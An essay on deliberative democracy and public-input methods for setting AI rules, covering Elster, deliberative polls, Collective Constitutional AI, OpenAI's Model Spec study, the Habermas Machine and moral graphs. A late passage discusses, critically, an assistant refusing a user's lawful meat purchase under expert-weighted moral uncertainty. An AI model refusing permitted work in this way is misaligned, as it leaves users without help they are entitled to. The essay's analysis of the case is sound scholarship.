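Alice and everyone else the assistant affects could argue about how it should behave before anyone counts their preferences. Supporters of deliberative democracy think that arguing in this way improves what people want. If they are right, a developer who asks people after they have heard one another's reasons will get better evidence than one who records their first reactions, and may even find that people agree.

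### How argument is supposed to change preferences

The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Elster's simplified account of it, politics should aim at rational agreement rather than a compromise between private interests, and the decisive political act is taking part in public debate, not casting a secret vote.

Habermas's theory rests on two premises. The first is that people can't state certain arguments in public. A resident can't tell a town meeting that a bypass should go ahead just because it would raise the value of her house, so she has to explain why it would be good for the town. That alone would only make her pay lip service to the common good. The second premise is that people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it.

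Elster warns against explaining this change in preferences by dissonance reduction, as in the case of Festinger's foreman, because preferences formed that way tend not to be autonomous. He thinks the theory has to rely on the power of reason to break down prejudice and selfishness, since people who give reasons also expose themselves to the reasons of others.

If both premises held, debate would lead people to consider future generations when forming their preferences. They would gain nothing by misreporting those preferences, and a group that reached agreement would not need a voting rule.

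### Elster's objections

Elster is largely sympathetic to the theory and wants to find where it needs strengthening. One weak point is unequal participation. Deliberation takes time, and the people who give it are disproportionately privileged. A demanding standard of debate could create a self-elected elite who take part because they want power. Forcing everyone to join in would be paternalistic.

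Disagreement may also remain. People can reasonably differ about the common good, and even if endless discussion would settle the matter, every real discussion has to stop, and the group must then vote. Elster concludes that changing people's preferences can supplement aggregation but never replace it. The group therefore still has to choose a voting rule, which is the choice that caused the trouble at step 4 of the proxy argument.

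A little discussion can be worse than none if it makes only some people public-spirited. Suppose the residents of three streets compete for a repair budget. After a debate, the residents of two streets drop their claims for the sake of the town, while those of the third keep theirs and get all the money.

Unanimity might only reflect conformity. A secret ballot lets people express a minority opinion, but it doesn't help if they have already abandoned that opinion because they saw which way the majority was going. Elster would therefore trust a democratic decision more if some people had voted against it. He also worries about groups whose members reinforce one another's biases, because they all make the same error, whereas the errors of selfish individuals may partly cancel out.

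Self-interest can influence even a sincere debate about the common good. When several policies would benefit everyone, members of a group can persuade themselves that the one that gives them an extra reward is the only one that works. For example, an AI company might sincerely conclude that the kind of model it already sells is the safest for the public.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polls in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material and bring them together, usually for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again in private. They don't have to reach a joint decision, which reduces the pressure to conform.

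Opinions often change considerably. In the first such poll, on crime in Britain in 1994, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reported on more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Their policy views and their feelings about the other party became much less polarised. A control group answered the same questions but did not join the discussions.

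Deliberation can change people's preferences without bringing them to a consensus. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used data from deliberative polls to test whether deliberation brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction, as with the five voters and the parks budget. Majorities then can't form a cycle. Deliberation did bring preferences closer to this pattern, especially on less prominent issues, but it didn't generally make people agree more about the best option. So Elster was right that a vote would still be necessary, though its result may be easier to interpret after deliberation.

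The format of a deliberation strongly affects its outcome. In an experiment that Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups. Most groups became more extreme and more uniform, even in their anonymous answers. They lacked a deliberative poll's mix of opinions and its opposing experts. But providing both is expensive and gives the organisers influence over the result, since they choose the experts and write the briefing.

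### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to write principles for a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the procedure:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
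2. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and moderation cut the statements to 275.
3. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by its support in both.
4. The researchers took the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, merged the similar ones and reworded them as instructions, such as to choose the most respectful response.
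5. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same.

The score in the third step is called group-aware consensus:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose group 1 contains two thirds of the participants. A statement with 95 per cent support in that group and 70 per cent in group 2 has about 87 per cent support overall and scores 0.67. A statement with 87 per cent support in each group has about the same overall support but scores 0.76. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

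This process aggregates preferences about principles instead of answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that it still involves a kind of majority rule over users who disagree. The score protects minorities somewhat, but only those large and distinctive enough for the software to identify as a group. If 5 per cent of each group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else supported it, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily.

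The researchers also made choices that participants didn't see. They based the cut-off on the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, because they wanted a document of similar length that would train reliably. They gave every principle equal weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Participants voted on one another's statements but didn't discuss them, so the process tested almost none of Habermas's theory. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced a more reflective result.

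The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often described good behaviour than behaviour to avoid. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the models about equally helpful but rated the company's slightly more harmless, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

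Public principles also made the model's stated opinions less like the public's. On survey questions about politics, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. People can hold firm political views and still want a model to stay out of politics, so a developer who copies their opinions isn't necessarily following their principles.

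These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test AI constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle in it.

The research appears to have had only a small effect on the models that Anthropic sells. In the Claude 3 model card (2024), Anthropic credited it with one additional principle, on respect for disability rights. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that the company released a new constitution in January 2026. Anthropic wrote that document itself and treats it as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major companies have explored democratic approaches to alignment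 but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

### Public input on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's 2025 study of the Model Spec started from people's rankings of answers instead of from principles. The participants lived in 19 countries, could all read English, and each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with the Spec and looked for changes to the document that would reduce the disagreement.

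The company tried two methods. In one, a researcher read the responses, proposed changes and used a model to check whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model did all of this itself. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the responses of a much larger public.

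This procedure aggregates rankings and then infers a general rule from particular answers. If most participants favor a blunt reply to a conspiracy theory about vaccines, they may want bluntness only about vaccines, about all of medicine or about every false belief. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also says that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

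OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less likely to adopt proposals that affected its highest-level rules. Because OpenAI uses the Spec as a framework for training and evaluation, the adopted changes could affect deployed models. However, the study didn't compare a model's behaviour before and after the changes, so it shows only that public input altered the document.

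### A constitution that citizens keep revising

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process for writing the constitution of a "sovereign" model, meaning one that a country develops as a public project. Citizens and a deliberative committee would draft, test, criticise and revise the constitution over several rounds. The paper argues that a public mandate gives such a project a democratic legitimacy that companies can't claim.

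It also addresses the concern that hostile participants could ruin the constitution. In its test, the constitution remained stable even when half the citizens were malevolent, provided that 75 per cent of the committee's seats went to people with good intentions. A random draw would rarely meet that condition, since a 20-member committee drawn from such a public would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including at least 15 well-intentioned members. Somebody would have to select members for their good intentions, and that person would have much of the power that the process was supposed to share. The test also doesn't show that the constitution would be good, since a bad one can be stable too.

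### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested a system that they named the Habermas Machine. It helps a small group write a statement that its members can all support:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether voting should be compulsory.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
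3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions.
4. Members judge the leading drafts and criticise the winner.
5. The system writes new drafts that respond to the criticisms, and members choose again.

Across the experiments, with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together, and a virtual assembly that matched the UK population produced similar results. The successful statements included dissenters' points while still respecting the majority.

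The machine depends on aggregation, because a voting rule chooses which draft to send back to the group. It also removes most of what Habermas thought would change people, because members write to a computer instead of defending their views to one another. The selfish resident never has to justify her bypass to her neighbours. Members' views may converge because the statement contains good reasons, or because people tend to accept a fluent summary presented as the group's view.

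Agreement can also come from avoiding the difficult part of a question. Five people might all accept a statement that voting matters and that any penalty for not voting should be fair, but disagree about whether to have a penalty. A developer couldn't use that statement to choose between the two answers the first rater compared. The experiments produced group statements and didn't change how any deployed model behaved.

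### The moral graph

In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to find out what lies behind people's opinions. They tested a method called moral graph elicitation on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked for advice.

A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method counts something as a value only if people use it to make choices and don't treat it merely as a means to something else. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion to a girl considering one. After reflection, they paid attention to whether she could consult experienced people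 she trusted, or connect the decision to her own faith and conscience.

Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser in that situation. Each judgement adds an arrow to a graph, and an algorithm identifies the values that the arrows most strongly favour. Suppose 60 of 100 participants start by valuing firm guidance, 30 value comfort and 10 value helping the girl consult people she trusts. Firm guidance would win an ordinary vote. But helping her consult people she trusts can win if most participants think that someone who moved to it from either of the other values would become wiser. In the trial, values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without anyone naming those people as experts in advance.

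This is still aggregation, but of judgements about which values are wiser. Majorities can form a cycle among values just as they can among answers, and the algorithm would then have to break the cycle in a way that participants hadn't chosen.

The designers chose how to define a value. A believer might object that the interview removed the most important part of her view, that scripture has authority whether or not the girl finds it helpful. She could recognise the wording about faith and conscience as hers and still feel that the interviewer had led her to it. Still, 89 per cent of participants considered the process and result fair, including when their own value hadn't won. The trial produced a graph but didn't train a deployed model on the winning values.

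### What a written principle leaves open

Principles can win wide agreement because they are vague. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could follow its instruction by supplying the answers because they will help the student pass, by refusing because cheating won't help the student learn, or by explaining the concepts without solving the problems. One statement from the public in Anthropic's study, that the AI should be fun, gives even less guidance.

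Slogans can also be ambiguous. Someone who writes "Family Values" may be describing a detailed concern about children's welfare or showing loyalty to a political side. If a developer puts the phrase into a constitution, whoever decides what it means will largely determine its effect.

Examples can reduce this vagueness. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that OpenAI's Model Spec reads like case law because it pairs principles with sample requests and acceptable and unacceptable answers. Edelman and colleagues similarly exempt real legal systems from their criticism because they have precedents and procedures for interpretation. But examples again raise the question of who judges them. If the public approves a broad principle and company staff write all the examples, the staff will decide most of the cases on which people disagree.

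### Standards for each social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards for each social role that an AI system plays. Everyone with a stake in a role would negotiate and agree on its standards. Each person needs to have reason to accept the standards, even if people have different aims and ideas of the good life.

The tenant-screening model shows how this differs from adding up preferences. A method that satisfies landlords' preference for reliable rent might reject any family that looks even slightly risky. Under a role standard, the model might consider only information relevant to the tenancy, give reasons for a rejection and let applicants correct mistakes. An applicant could accept those rules and still not get the flat. Her preferences are still evidence of how the rules would affect her, but the model's task is to apply the rules rather than maximise total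 preference satisfaction.

This approach draws on contractualism, the moral theory that principles are acceptable if people could justify them to one another. It answers Elster's objection to treating citizens as consumers, because the applicants have standing even though they aren't customers. It also allows different systems to follow different standards. A debate coach can argue one side on compulsory voting, while a public information service should explain both.

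Negotiating standards for every role would cost far more than collecting clicks, and would favour groups that can afford to keep sending representatives. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups and regulators could speak for members of the public who lack technical knowledge, though those organisations have their own interests. A developer could use a model to simulate what the parties would agree to, but would have to decide whose objections counted as reasonable. Existing roles aren't always a safe guide either, since landlords in many places once considered it normal to refuse tenants because of their race. And a general-purpose assistant can be a tutor, a secretary and a confidant in one conversation, so it has no settled role to start from.

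### Structured models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the argument to institutions. It describes how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for investors. A model that perfectly served the company's aims could therefore still work against its users. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to share "thick models of value", which record how values relate to one another and why people hold them.

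They compare such a model to a grammar. A grammar limits what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say, and a thick model should limit what counts as a value without choosing people's values for them. They describe four kinds of limit, which a designer could combine:

| Limit | What might pass | What it should keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Subject or format | A criterion that is part of living well | Acquiring wealth, which is a means to other ends |
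| Link to a practice | A norm that a community accepts and uses to cooperate | A passing trend |
| Fitness | Honesty, which is useful in many situations and to many people | A preference that makes sense only locally |
| Improvement | Respect, if it explains when to be honest and when to be tactful | A change that comes from pressure or manipulation |

Under one proposal, an intermediary would negotiate for thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much its product had improved their lives, judged by the users' own values. Users would no longer have to judge every model alone, and the company would have less reason to maximise the time they spent talking to it.

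Edelman and colleagues describe this third approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The intermediary would need a measure of how well people's lives were going, and companies would have an incentive to influence whatever it measured. Their comparison with grammar also understates how much the limits can exclude. A family in debt may care about money more urgently than about anything the first limit allows, and some religious people regard obedience as a value because its worth doesn't depend on improving their lives. The designers at least have to state these exclusions openly, so people can dispute them, whereas similar choices in a reward model are hidden in the raters' instructions and the selection of answers.

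### What a fair procedure adds

People can object to how a company makes rules even if they like the rules. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that a few private firms are effectively writing the rules for American life without input from citizens, an objection she could make even if she approved of every rule.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether this kind of complaint can justify giving the public control. They distinguish deciding what rules an AI should follow from making it follow them. RLHF and constitutional AI are methods for the second, and a developer can use them to implement the views of experts or of the public. Collecting preferences from thousands of people therefore doesn't make a process democratic.

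The case for democracy begins with moral uncertainty. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and about whether moral questions have a single right answer, so a developer cannot justify its rules by proving them correct. A democratic procedure can justify them politically instead, because the people affected had a say.

Some supporters add that participation leads to better rules, because people know their own interests or because large groups make fewer mistakes. Steingrüber and Baum reply that experts can vote too and gain the same advantage from numbers. The claim about mistakes also depends on there being a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts that motivated the democratic approach.

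A second argument doesn't depend on better results. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. Its user has to live by a standard she rejects. For this to favour democracy over experts, Steingrüber and Baum think its supporters must establish four things:

- A model's rules can coerce people.
- The coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure would justify it.
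- Experts couldn't prevent or justify it in some other way.

Whether the user is coerced depends on her alternatives. The refusal restricts her no more than a vegan shop does if she can easily buy the meat herself or use another assistant, but it takes away a real freedom if everyone has to shop through this assistant. Keeping several different models available could therefore prevent coercion without a public vote on any of them. But that wouldn't protect people who can't choose the model, such as the landlord's applicants.

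Experts might also justify a rule by weighing moral theories according to how likely each is to be true. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that buying meat is seriously wrong. They score helping a user buy it at −10 if it is wrong and 2 if it isn't, and refusing at 0 in both cases. Helping has an expected score of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 2 = −0.4, so the assistant should refuse. This may be prudent, but it would subject the user to a moral view that the experts consider probably false, and they would still have to explain why their probabilities should count for more than hers.

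Democratic procedures also need justification, because equal votes and open discussion are moral commitments that some of the people affected may reject. Even the deliberative council that Bachmann and colleagues suggest for weighting groups would need someone to appoint it and set its rules. Steingrüber and Baum also fear that people with very different values will agree only on a minimum too weak to regulate an AI. If the developer then adds stronger rules, it may impose them on people who never accepted them. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public input on selected questions, and safeguards against a single dominant AI.

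Suppose a company and a fairly chosen assembly independently adopted the same rule about meat, and the user thought it was wrong. The assembly's procedure would give her no reason to change her mind, but it could give her a reason to put up with the rule. She would have had the same chance as anyone else to influence it, nobody's opinion would have counted for more because they owned the model, and she could try to persuade a later assembly to repeal it.

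None of this applies if participants can't affect the outcome. Elster argues that political activity gives people self-respect only as a by-product of trying to achieve something else. The Chartists, who campaigned for voting rights in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect from their struggle because they believed they might win. Huang and colleagues told participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot. It did, but Anthropic decided which of those rules to use in the models it sold.
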